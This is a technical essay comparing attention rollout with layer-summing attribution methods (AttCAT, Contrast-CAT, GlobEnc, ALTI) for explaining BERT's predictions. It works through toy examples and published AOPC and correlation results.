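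The benchmarks also provide slight support for this. An older method, TransAtt, also combines layers by rollout but multiplies matrices based on relevance scores and gradients. In tests by Qiang and colleagues, it had a higher AOPC than plain rollout on five of six datasets.

### Why the last layer scores zero

The zeros at L11 don't depend on similar embeddings either. In layer 12, only [CLS] can have a nonzero gradient, so every other token's impact score is exactly zero. The scores would be zero even if the vectors for [CLS] and "not" were at right angles.

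We would expect similar embeddings to give the tokens similar scores, but not to make those scores small. Suppose a classifier averages all eight final vectors and multiplies the result by a set of weights. If the vectors are identical and the class score is 4, each token's score (the gradient times its embedding) is 0.5.

The scores just below the last layer may be small for a related reason. A word's layer-11 vector can affect the prediction only if [CLS] attends to it in layer 12. In an eight-token sentence, a word's layer-11 vector therefore has one route to the prediction, while its layer-10 vector has 8 and its layer-9 vector has 64. More routes give the word more ways to affect the prediction, but they don't guarantee a higher score, since their effects can cancel.

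This also affects the reasoning behind AttCAT. Qiang and colleagues start from the idea that the class score could be a weighted sum of all the tokens' final vectors. If the score depends only on [CLS]'s final vector, the weights for all the words are zero. The last layer alone then can't explain how the words contribute, so AttCAT needs the earlier layers whether or not rollout works.

Some details of the heatmap are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Only [CLS] should be able to have a nonzero score in layer 12, but it has 0.00 there and in every other row, which a small attention weight might explain. "movie" has −0.00 at L11, which suggests a tiny negative number rather than an exact zero. L0 may be the input embedding, which would make L11 the output of layer 11. Hartog and colleagues mention that the original code collects gradients with hooks, functions attached to particular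 points in the network, so the scores also depend on where the hooks are attached.

None of this changes what we can learn from the "Rollout" row, which comes from multiplying small scores without an identity term. The scores probably fade in the last layers more because of the [CLS] classifier than because the embeddings are similar. The heatmap also can't show how uniform attention affects rollout, since that depends on the attention matrices.

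### What uniform layers do to rollout

The objection about uniform attention has more to it. Suppose a model has one layer with informative attention, followed by k layers in which every token attends equally to all n tokens. In those later layers, rollout uses the matrix ½I + ½U, where every entry of U is 1/n. Averaging numbers that are already equal changes nothing, so UU = U. Multiplying k of these matrices together therefore gives

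(½I + ½U)ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ I + (1 − 2⁻ᵏ) U

When we multiply this by the first layer's rollout matrix, the [CLS] row becomes

2⁻ᵏ · ([CLS] row of the first layer) + (1 − 2⁻ᵏ) · (column means of the first layer)

Take a text with three tokens, [CLS], "not" and "good", and this first layer:

| Row | [CLS] | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "not" | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| "good" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
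| Column mean | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The first layer's [CLS] row gives "not" eight times the weight of "good". Adding uniform layers on top changes the rollout scores for [CLS] as follows:

| Uniform layers added | [CLS] | "not" | "good" | Ratio of "not" to "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.2875 | 0.40 | 0.3125 | 1.28 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1.14 |

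After three layers of uniform attention, the rollout scores barely show that [CLS] itself attended mostly to "not", even if that was how the model recognised a negative review.

But the shallow layer still has influence. Uniform layers weight all tokens equally, so every difference between the final scores comes from the first layer. At first the scores reflect only the attention of [CLS] in that layer, and in the end they reflect the average attention of all the tokens.

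Other deep layers can't erase the shallow layer's effect either. The [CLS] row of a rollout is always a weighted average of the rows from the shallow layers, so in this example the score for "not" stays between 0.10 and 0.70 whatever layers follow.

Uniform attention can suppress the deep layers, because uniform layers weaken an informative layer above them more than one below. If we put the three uniform layers first and the informative layer on top, the [CLS] scores are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. With eleven uniform layers, all three scores are almost exactly one third. By then, every position in rollout's calculation contains nearly the same mixture of input tokens, so it hardly matters which position [CLS] attends to.

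The model that Abnar and Zuidema trained resembles the case with three uniform layers on top. Its raw attention was almost uniform in layers 4 to 6, yet rollout's agreement with blank-out kept improving in those layers. In the example, [CLS] drops from the highest of the three scores to the lowest, which fits the earlier explanation that the improvement came partly from the falling score of [CLS].

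### When rollout behaves like a sum

In a model with only two layers, rollout even contains each layer's attention as a separate term:

R = ¼(I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁)

*From Transformer to Biology* (2024) used this expansion to study a two-layer model of the game Pac-Man. In the [CLS] row, the product term A₂A₁ was so much smaller than the other two attention terms that leaving it out hardly changed the rollout scores. For that model, rollout was close to a simple sum of the two layers.

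The product term A₂A₁ was small as measured by its norm, which can be misleading. Each of its rows still sums to one, as in A₁ and A₂. A row spread evenly over the model's 225 tokens would have a norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of only 0.07, compared with 1 if all the weight were on a single token. So the product term probably carried as much total weight as the others but spread it thinly.

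The same shortcut fails for the earlier two-layer example with "not" and "like", where the product term supplies 0.145 of the 0.245 that "not" receives. It would fail completely in BERT-base, because terms with only one attention step make up 0.3% of a 12-layer rollout.

### How this applies to BERT

Much of BERT's deep attention goes to [SEP], so it isn't uniform. We can adapt the calculation by having every token give all its attention to the same token in the later layers. The [CLS] row then moves towards that token's row instead of the column means. If the token is "good" and there are three such layers, the scores for [CLS], "not" and "good" are 0.16, 0.14 and 0.71. "Good" ranks far above "not", although [CLS] originally attended much more to "not".

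In BERT, rollout could therefore mostly show what [SEP] attended to in the shallow layers. That would poorly explain a prediction made from [CLS], but the scores would still come from the shallow layers.

How much of the original [CLS] row remains also depends on the weight given to the residual connection. Rollout uses ½ by convention, but some models are designed to weight it differently. DINOv2, for example, learns a separate factor for each dimension of the vectors, as Rola points out. For BERT, Qiang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that information flows through the residual connection three times as often as through attention. If we use the corresponding weight of ¾ in the example with three uniform layers, the ratio of "not" to "good" is 1.79 instead of 1.28. After eleven uniform layers, 4% of the original [CLS] row remains instead of 0.05%.

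Qiang and colleagues also tried ordinary rollout on a negative film review from SST-2 and found that it gave the words almost uniform scores. This is better evidence for their complaint than the heatmap because it tests rollout itself, though again on a single text. In Liang and colleagues' rollout matrices, by contrast, a few unimportant tokens had nearly all the weight.

Part of the disagreement could come from how researchers turn the matrix into one score per token. The rollout formula printed by Hartog and colleagues averages over the matrix's second index instead of taking the [CLS] row. If that means averaging along each row, every token gets the same score regardless of the text, the model or what its shallow and deep layers do, because each row sums to one.

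## What happens when layer scores are added instead of multiplied?

Adding the layers' scores avoids the problems behind AttCAT's "Rollout" row, since one tiny or negative score no longer determines the whole result. In published tests, methods that add layer scores often do well on BERT, but the tests provide much less evidence about whether the adding is the reason.

AttCAT gives every layer the same weight:

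Sᵢ = sᵢ⁽¹⁾ + sᵢ⁽²⁾ + … + sᵢ⁽¹²⁾

where sᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the impact score of token i at layer l. Qiang and colleagues motivate the sum by the residual connection. They describe the information in a token's vector as the information it had one layer below plus its interactions with the other tokens. Applied from the last layer down to the first, this makes the final vector the original input plus the interactions from every layer.

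### AttCAT's results on BERT

Qiang and colleagues compared AttCAT with seven other methods on six datasets. Amazon and Yelp are two more collections of reviews, and QQP contains pairs of questions that may be duplicates. These are the AOPC scores for BERT, where higher is better. CAT is AttCAT without the attention weights.

| Method | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | Amazon | Yelp | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
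| Raw attention | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.384 | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Rollout | 0.286 | 0.139 | 0.151 | 0.324 | 0.277 | 0.331 |
| TransAtt | 0.354 | 0.145 | 0.130 | 0.415 | 0.434 | 0.421 |
| CAT | 0.352 | 0.134 | 0.157 | 0.409 | 0.421 | 0.406 |
| AttCAT | 0.371 | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.457 | 0.473 | 0.528 |

AttCAT has the highest AOPC on five datasets and the best log-odds on all six. Rollout does worse than raw attention on four datasets but better on MNLI and IMDb, so even in these tests, multiplying attention across layers doesn't always make an explanation worse.

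The methods hardly differ on QQP. If we delete words from two matching questions, they stop matching and the model's prediction should change. If the questions were already different, they will probably still look different whatever we delete, so many pairs don't help us tell a good method from a bad one.

The log-odds for QQP and MNLI are strange because they are positive for every method. Taken literally, this means that masking the most important words made the model more confident on average. AttCAT's scores of 0.073 and 0.008 are the best there only because they are the smallest increases. Qiang and colleagues reported no error bars, and they used 2,000 randomly chosen texts each for Amazon, Yelp and IMDb.

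### What else differs between AttCAT and rollout

AttCAT adds impact scores, while rollout multiplies attention matrices. To tell whether adding is better, we would also need results for adding attention weights and for multiplying impact scores, which the table doesn't include. Qiang and colleagues support summation with a comparison of heatmaps for a single sentence, where the row of zeros comes from multiplying small numbers without an identity term.

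AttCAT's scores differ from rollout's in a way that matters for AOPC. Rollout uses no information about the predicted class, so it gives the same scores for "positive" and "negative". AttCAT's scores have signs. In "i do not like this movie", AttCAT puts "like" at the bottom because it counts against the "negative" label. Rollout can't make this distinction, and may put "like" near the top if it receives a lot of attention. Deleting the word would then probably raise the probability of "negative" and lower rollout's AOPC. AttCAT's advantage here comes from the gradient and would exist even with a single layer.

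*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that multiplication isn't the problem. It tested GAE, which weights attention by gradients, adds the identity matrix at each layer and multiplies the layers together. On BERT-base, GAE had a higher AOPC than AttCAT on four of five datasets and tied on the fifth, QQP. It scored 0.423 against 0.405 on SST-2, and 0.384 against 0.340 on IMDb.

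The difference on SST-2 is too small to support a strong conclusion. Song and colleagues' own method is a version of GAE that ignores attention heads they consider irrelevant. When they chose the heads to ignore at random, AOPC on SST-2 still rose from 0.423 to 0.432. But at least, a method that multiplies across layers can perform about as well as one that adds.

*GlobEnc* (2022) gives further evidence for this. It replaced attention weights with scores that also reflect the vectors and the residual connection. On BERT, these scores agreed better with a gradient-based reference when rolled out over several layers than when taken from one layer alone, especially in the deeper layers.

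### The lead over rollout varies

Three later papers repeated the comparison. Besides Song and colleagues, they are Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, who adapted AttCAT's code, and *Contrast-CAT*, which also used it. On SST-2 they all put AttCAT clearly ahead of rollout, by 0.07 to 0.13. On IMDb they disagree:

| AOPC on IMDb | Raw attention | Rollout | AttCAT | AttCAT's lead over rollout |
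|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiang and colleagues | 0.298 | 0.331 | 0.528 | 0.197 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.354 | 0.334 | 0.340 | 0.006 |
| Azarkhalili and Libbrecht | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.371 | 0.017 |
| *Contrast-CAT* | 0.335 | 0.339 | 0.644 | 0.305 |

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht masked words to compute AOPC, while Qiang and colleagues deleted them, and the two studies may also have used different fine-tuned models. Neither difference obviously explains why rollout's score stays within 0.023 across the four tests while AttCAT's ranges from 0.340 to 0.644.

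On AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, AttCAT beat rollout by 0.387 to 0.249 in Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's test but lost by 0.289 to 0.300 on BERT-base in *Contrast-CAT*.

Song and colleagues also tested question answering by counting how many tokens of the correct answer were among the 20 highest-scoring tokens. On SQuADv1, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, BERT-base's last-layer attention scored 36.3, AttCAT 31.4 and rollout 4.6. On SQuADv2, which adds questions with no answer, AttCAT scored well above both. This measure favors methods that highlight the answer, but the words that led the model to the answer may be elsewhere in the passage.

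### Contrast-CAT, step by step

*Contrast-CAT* keeps AttCAT's sum over layers but changes what goes into it. The argument is that a token's embedding contains a lot that has nothing to do with the predicted class, and that multiplying it by the gradient doesn't remove all of this. The method therefore compares the text with others that the model places firmly in a different class:

1. For each class, take 30 reference texts from the training data to which the model gives a probability below 0.001 for that class. For the review "It is very slow.", which the model calls negative, one reference is "It is a whole lot of fun".
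2. At every layer, subtract the reference's embedding from the review's embedding for each token. Multiply the difference by the gradient, add up the 768 products and weight the result by the token's average attention.
3. Add up the 12 layers. This gives one list of token scores per reference.
4. Test each list by deleting its top tokens one at a time and recording how far the predicted probability falls. Discard every list whose average drop is less than one standard deviation above the mean, and average the rest.

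A small example shows what the subtraction can do. Leave out the attention weights and suppose that the gradient is (0.3, 0.2) for both tokens:

| Token | Embedding | Reference | Score without contrast | Score with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slow" | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| "it" | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | 1.0 | 0 |

Without the reference, "it" scores highest because its second number is large, even though that number is the same in the positive review. BERT's embeddings also have a dominant dimension like this, so subtracting a reference may help for the same reason that removing this dimension helps when comparing words.

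The formula seems to pair tokens by position, which is harder to justify. In the example above, "slow" would be compared with "whole" only because both are the fourth word. Averaging over several references should reduce the effect of these chance pairings.

### How much the contrast adds

The method's AOPC on BERT-base, averaged over Amazon, Yelp, SST-2 and IMDb, was 0.696, compared with 0.526 for AttCAT and 0.319 for rollout. It also had the smallest drop when the lowest-scored tokens were removed first. On SST-2 the drop was 0.147, compared with 0.205 for AttCAT and 0.373 for rollout.

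Most of the lead comes from step 4. *Contrast-CAT* reports what happens as the components come in one by one:

| Version | Average AOPC |
|---|---|
| No multiple references, attention weights or deletion test | 0.456 |
| With multiple references | 0.506 |
| With attention weights too | 0.556 |
| With the deletion test too | 0.696 |

Without the deletion test, the lead over AttCAT is only 0.03. The test keeps the lists whose top tokens lower the probability most when deleted, and AOPC then measures nearly the same thing. Loosening the threshold to one standard deviation below the mean lowers the average to 0.577.

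Someone who wants an explanation can legitimately make this selection, since it needs only the model's own outputs. But AttCAT produces only one list to choose from, so the gap of 0.17 is weak evidence about the value of contrasting embeddings.

The choice of reference matters. The average AOPC fell to 0.129 with references from the same class as the text. With random references it was 0.519, about the same as AttCAT's.

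### Does the layer ablation show that shallow layers matter?

*Contrast-CAT* uses all the layers because earlier research found different kinds of information at different depths, from details of phrases to broader meaning. It tests this choice by varying the number of layers in the sum. Using all of them gave 1.52 times the AOPC of the penultimate layer alone and improved the log-odds result by a factor of 3.05. Summing three layers was enough to get most of the gain.

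Dividing the final averages by these factors gives layer 11 alone an AOPC of about 0.46. With good scores and the deletion test, this one deep layer therefore did better than rollout did with all twelve layers (0.32). The factor of 3.05 is harder to interpret because it is a ratio of numbers that were evidently rescaled, and such a ratio depends on where the scale puts zero. The sign suggests the rescaling, since a log ratio should be negative when the probability falls, but all the published values are positive.

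The ablation starts with layer 11, and *Contrast-CAT* doesn't state the order in which the other layers are added. If they are added from the top down, the first three are all deep layers, and most of the improvement doesn't come from the shallow ones. If the second and third are layers 1 and 2, the same curve would be good evidence that shallow layers help.

Adding more layers could help even if no layer contributed anything unique. Suppose each layer's score is the correct value plus an independent error of typical size 1. The average of any three layers then has a typical error of 0.58, and the average of twelve has 0.29. Averaging alone would therefore also produce a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. Only leaving out particular layers can separate the two explanations.

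### Counting the same influence at every layer

A more basic objection to adding layer scores is that it counts the same contribution twice. Everything layer 3 contributes to the prediction has to pass through layer 4, so a complete account of the prediction at layer 4 already includes layer 3's contribution.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the family of methods that includes TransAtt, starts with the class score and passes it from layer to layer. In Song and colleagues' formulation, the relevance scores at each layer must have the same total as those at the next. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this conservation as an advantage over attention alone. Adding the scores from all the layers of such a method would give a multiple of the class score.

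Here is a network small enough to check by hand. Each token is one number: [CLS] is 0, "dull" is 4 and "plot" is 2. Layer 1 adds half of "dull" to "plot", which becomes 4. Layer 2 adds a quarter of "dull" and all of "plot" to [CLS], which becomes 1 + 4 = 5. That is the score for "negative". Multiplying each number by its gradient, as CAT does, gives:

| | [CLS] | "dull" | "plot" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
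| Input | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Sum | 5 | 4 | 6 | 15 |

The scores in each of the three rows add up to the output, so the summed scores add up to three times the output. This tripling doesn't affect deletion tests, which use only the order of the scores. The problem is that adding the rows also changes the order. Setting "dull" to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting "plot" to zero lowers it by 2, matching the input row, but the sum ranks "plot" first.

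BERT is not linear, and AttCAT's attention weights change the layer totals, so its scores don't repeat the output exactly. Nonlinearity is also the best argument for using several layers. For example, if the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is followed by a layer that passes its result on unchanged, the gradient and score at the input are both zero when x = 2. One layer up, the value and gradient are both 1, so the score is 1, and the sum includes an influence that the input gradient misses.

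Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, also fixes this, without adding layer scores. It averages the gradient over many steps between a baseline and the input, and it gives the correct answer of 1 in this example while scoring only the input. It counts each influence once, and in tests by Azarkhalili and Libbrecht it did about as well as AttCAT, which sums over layers. Its AOPC averaged 0.397 over five datasets, against 0.404 for AttCAT.

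### Equal weights

Qiang and colleagues don't derive the equal weights, and their description of the layers suggests different ones. Suppose a token starts at 5 and its interactions add 1 in each of three layers, so its value goes to 6, 7 and then 8. The final value includes each addition once, but the sum of the three layers' values is 21, which counts the input and the first addition three times, the second twice and the third once. With 12 layers and a constant gradient, an addition in layer 1 would count 12 times as much as an equal addition in layer 12.

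In BERT, the gradients change from layer to layer, so the true proportions are unknown. Still, adding layer scores this way can exaggerate the shallow layers' contribution as easily as rollout is said to hide it.

One argument for weighting the layers equally is that the product of an embedding and its gradient doesn't depend on the layer's scale. If we double all of a layer's embeddings and halve the model weights applied to them, the gradient halves and the product stays the same. The layers' scores are therefore all in the units of the class score, and no layer dominates just because its vectors are longer.

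AttCAT loses part of this advantage when it multiplies by attention. If the attention weight is the average that a token receives, the weights in a layer sum to one, so they average 0.125 in an eight-token sentence. But if [SEP] receives half of the attention, as it roughly does in BERT's layers 6 to 10, the other seven tokens average only 0.071, and their scores shrink by 43% in those layers. The words' weights therefore differ between layers, depending on how much attention [SEP] receives.

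### Tracing the scores back to the words

In the small network, "plot" ranked first because its layer-1 vector already contained half of "dull", and the sum credited the whole vector to "plot". The same happens in BERT, where Brunner and colleagues estimate that most of a deep embedding comes from other tokens. Qiang and colleagues describe this mixing but still add every position's score to the word that started there, as does *Contrast-CAT*.

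The error may often be small, because much of the mixing is between neighbouring words and a misplaced score may land only a word or two away. Almost half of the total score for "not" in AttCAT's heatmap comes from the first two rows, where little mixing has happened. But "not" and "like" are also neighbours, and swapping their scores would ruin the explanation.

In the small network, we can correct the error exactly. Two of the 4 points that "plot" has at layer 1 belong to "dull". Moving them gives 3 for "dull" and 2 for "plot", the same as the input row. The 5 points at layer 2 also divide into 3 and 2. Once we trace every layer's points back to the words, the scores are the same at each layer, so adding them changes only the scale. For BERT, the correction requires a good estimate of how much of each word every position contains, and attention weights alone don't provide one.

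## Can a better measure of mixing repair rollout?

Rollout's matrices depend on the assumptions that attention weights show how much each token contributes and that half of every new vector comes through the residual connection. Researchers have checked both assumptions in BERT, and neither holds. Most of the repairs they propose still multiply one matrix per layer and change only what goes into the matrices. These repairs therefore also test whether multiplication hides the shallow layers, because if it does, better matrices shouldn't help much.

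### Lengths instead of weights

Attention weights leave out the lengths of the vectors they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and f turns a token's embedding into the vector the head would add if the weight were 1. Their norm-based score is ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, the length of the vector the head actually adds. To score a whole layer, we add up a token's vectors from all 12 heads and measure the length of the sum.

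They applied this to BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Special tokens, commas and full stops received large attention weights but contributed little, because their vectors were short. For [SEP], the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so heads that attend to it more tend to get less from it per unit of attention. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

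Norm-based scores therefore reduce the large share that rollout gives to [SEP] in BERT's deep layers. They also reduce the share of common words such as "the", whose vectors tend to be shorter than those of rare words.

### How much comes through the residual connection?

In a second study, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, added the residual connection and the layer normalisation that follows it. Normalisation looks like an obstacle, since it rescales the whole sum at once. But we can apply it to each part of the sum separately if we divide every part by the standard deviation of the whole:

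g(yⱼ) = γ ⊙ (yⱼ − mean(yⱼ)) / s(y)

Here yⱼ is the part from token j, s(y) is the standard deviation of the full sum, γ is the learned scale, and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication. The rescaled parts add up exactly to the output, apart from a learned offset.

They then sorted the parts into two groups. One comes from the other tokens, and the other comes from the token's own incoming vector, either through the residual connection or through attention to itself. The mixing ratio compares their lengths:

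r = ‖part from other tokens‖ / (‖part from other tokens‖ + ‖part from the token itself‖)

If the two parts have lengths 2 and 8, the ratio is 20%. These are the averages for BERT-base on the same Wikipedia passages:

| What the calculation uses | Average mixing ratio |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Attention weights averaged with the identity, as in rollout | 48.6% |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 85.2% |
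| Vector lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3% |
| Vector lengths, with the residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% |

Rollout therefore assumes more than twice the measured mixing. The result was similar across training runs and datasets, averaging 17.5% across 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random starting points, and between 18% and 19% on film reviews, sentence pairs and news. Larger models mixed less, with 14.9% for BERT-large compared with 37.3% for a two-layer BERT.

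Kobayashi and colleagues give three reasons for the low ratio. The value and output matrices tend to shrink vectors slightly, attention often goes to tokens whose vectors are short, and the learned scale in the normalisation step gives more weight to what came through the residual connection.

Individual ratios varied widely around the average, though, from 1.3% to 61.3%. They were generally higher in the shallow layers, but in BERT-base the ratio for [CLS] peaked in the last layer or the one before it. A single residual weight for all layers and tokens is therefore probably wrong for [CLS] in these late layers, where it matters most to a classifier. Kobayashi and colleagues link this late mixing to one of BERT's training tasks, deciding whether one text follows another, so fine-tuning may change the mixing.

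Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, object that the ratio makes BERT look less contextual than it is, because the residual connection in layer 9 carries a vector that eight layers have already mixed. They are right that 81.2% is a share of the incoming vector, not of the original word. But this isn't a problem for rollout, which traces the earlier mixing by multiplying the layers' matrices.

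With the measured mixing ratio, rollout comes close to an estimate based on gradients. Suppose each of 53 tokens gets 18.8% of its new vector evenly from the other 52 in every layer. After 12 layers, about 9.5% of its final vector would still come from the input at its own position. Brunner and colleagues estimated a median of 10.7% from gradients, while rollout with the usual weight of one half gave 1.9%. The match may be partly luck, since real attention isn't even and the mixing ratio leaves out the feed-forward networks.

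### The most influential paths

The three-to-one figure that Qiang and colleagues cite for residual connections comes from *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020). They measured the influence of a path from an input word to the prediction by multiplying the gradients along it. Checking every path would take too long, so they built a strong path one layer at a time. At each layer, the path goes through either an attention head or the residual connection.

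Across seven tasks, residual connections made up 75.4% of the nodes on the identified paths. Six of the tasks tested grammar in a smaller, six-layer BERT, and the seventh used BERT-base on 220 short film reviews from SST-2.

This is a count of steps on the strongest paths, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of each vector comes through the residual connection. On the film reviews, these paths carried only about 1% of the total influence. Still, when Lu and colleagues set every node off these paths to zero, BERT-base classified 86% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92% for the intact model. When they replaced each residual step with all the attention heads of that layer, accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing. Both changes to the model are drastic, but the results are consistent with the mixing ratio in suggesting that the residual connection carries more than the half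 that rollout assigns it.

### The three-token example with a larger residual weight

A residual weight of 0.8 is close to what Kobayashi and colleagues measured. We can use it in the earlier example, in which [CLS] attends mostly to "not" in the first layer and three layers of uniform attention follow. The first layer's attention stays the same, but its rollout matrix changes too, because attention now gets a weight of only 0.2:

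| Row | [CLS] | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| "not" | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| "good" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Column mean | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Each uniform layer keeps 80% of the part that is specific to [CLS], so three of them keep 0.8³, or 51%. The other 49% comes from the column means, so the score for "not", for example, is 0.512 × 0.16 + 0.488 × 0.36 = 0.258.

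| Residual weight | [CLS]-specific part that survives | [CLS] | "not" | "good" | Ratio of "not" to "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.288 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 1.28 |
| 0.8 | 51% | 0.566 | 0.258 | 0.176 | 1.46 |

Four times as much of the [CLS] row survives, and after eleven uniform layers 8.6% would remain instead of 0.05%. But the ratio of "not" to "good" improves only from 1.28 to 1.46, although it was 8 in the first layer. With less mixing, [CLS] takes only 0.16 from "not" to begin with, and the uniform layers then add almost equal amounts of both words. (The earlier calculation with a weight of ¾ gave 1.79 because it changed only the uniform layers.)

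A better residual weight preserves more of the shallow layers' contribution, but it can't correct misleading attention weights in deep layers. If [CLS] gets little from "good" in those layers because the vector for "good" is short, the matrices must also reflect its length.

### GlobEnc: the whole layer in one matrix

GlobEnc combines the norm-based scores with the actual residual connection and both of the layer's normalisation steps. For each pair of tokens, it first computes the part of token i's new vector that comes from token j:

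zᵢ←ⱼ = Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ) + (xᵢ if i = j)

GlobEnc sums over the 12 heads, applies the rescaling function g once for each of the two normalisation steps, and takes the length of the result. These lengths fill the layer's matrix, and GlobEnc multiplies the matrices of all 12 layers as rollout does. It needs no separate identity matrix because each token's own vector is already included. It omits what the feed-forward network adds, since a nonlinear function doesn't split neatly into one part per token.

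*GlobEnc* tested this on BERT-base models fine-tuned for three tasks, including HateXplain, a dataset for detecting hate speech. The reference was a saliency score for each input token, the length of its embedding multiplied number by number by the gradient. All the versions below combine their layers by rollout, and the numbers are average rank correlations with the reference:

| What goes into each layer's matrix | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
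|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, residual fixed at half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, residual fixed at half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

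Standard rollout (first row) is no better than chance on two of the tasks. Correcting only the residual share helps, and using vector lengths helps more on SST-2 and MNLI. With both changes, the correlation reaches 0.66 to 0.75. Every version multiplies twelve matrices, so the multiplication can't be why standard rollout fails here. Herasimchyk and colleagues also found that measured shares helped in text-generating models.

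The fifth row shows that adding the first normalisation makes the scores more complete but sharply lowers the correlation. *GlobEnc* found that in a few dimensions the two normalisation steps have extreme learned weights that counteract each other, so including only one step exaggerates those dimensions. The mixing ratio of 18.8% also includes only the first normalisation, but the ratio without it was 22.3%, so a residual weight of about 0.8 is reasonable either way.

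### What happens as GlobEnc adds layers

If multiplying in the deep layers erased what the shallow ones contributed, rollout should get worse as we add them. *GlobEnc* checked this on SST-2 by comparing two kinds of score with the same saliency reference. One uses a single layer's matrix, and the other multiplies all the matrices up to that layer:

| Correlation with saliency | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
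|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc's matrix for that layer alone | −0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| GlobEnc, rolled out up to that layer | −0.47 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Vector lengths without the residual, that layer alone | −0.50 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Vector lengths without the residual, rolled out | −0.50 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

With GlobEnc's matrices, rollout does far better than a single layer's matrix, especially in the deep layers. Its correlation also rises slightly between layers 6 and 12, so multiplying in six more layers causes no loss that this test can detect. When the matrices leave out the residual connection, rolling out all 12 layers gives a correlation of only 0.44, compared with 0.40 for layer 12 alone. Rollout is therefore useful mainly when each matrix includes the residual connection.

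The curve flattens after the first few layers. *GlobEnc* concludes that BERT identifies the decisive tokens early and that the deeper layers only slightly adjust their order. That would mean the shallow layers largely determine the explanation, the opposite of the claim that rollout suppresses them.

The curve may also be flat because each added layer only averages the rows that earlier layers produced. Once these rows rank the words in much the same order, further averaging can't change the ranking much, whatever BERT does in its deep layers. The curve therefore shows that the deep layers hardly affect the rollout scores, but it is weaker evidence about how much they affect the prediction.

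Speed is one practical reason to use such matrices instead of gradients. For 256 film reviews, computing gradient-based scores for every pair of tokens in every layer took about two hours, while computing all the matrices based on weights and lengths took five seconds.

### ALTI: distance instead of length

The length of a vector ignores its direction. Suppose a token's new vector is the sum of three parts:

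| Source | Part | Share by length | Share by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | (5, 0) | 59% | 60% |
| "like" | (−2, 0) | 24% | 0% |
| "movie" | (1, 1) | 17% | 40% |
| Sum | (4, 1) | | |

By length, "like" contributes more than "movie", although it pulls against the result. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore measure how close each part is to the sum. Their method is called ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions). If y is a token's vector after attention, the residual connection and the first normalisation, and Tⱼ is the part from token j, the contribution is

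cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tⱼ‖₁) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − Tₖ‖₁)

‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's numbers. In the example, ‖y‖₁ is 5, and the distances from the three parts to y are 2, 7 and 3. Subtracting each distance from 5 and replacing the negative result with 0 gives 3, 0 and 2, which ALTI divides by their total. ALTI then multiplies the layers' matrices as rollout does.

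Adding absolute values instead of squares also limits the effect of BERT's dominant dimensions. In the vector (10, 1, 1, 1), the first number makes up 97% of the squared length but only 77% of the sum. The benefit on BERT is modest. Comprehensiveness, a deletion measure like AOPC, was 0.317 on SST-2 with this distance and 0.300 with Euclidean distance.

The improvement over standard rollout was much larger. These are comprehensiveness scores for BERT, where higher is better. The last column is for a task in which the model predicts whether a hidden verb is singular or plural:

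| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDb | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

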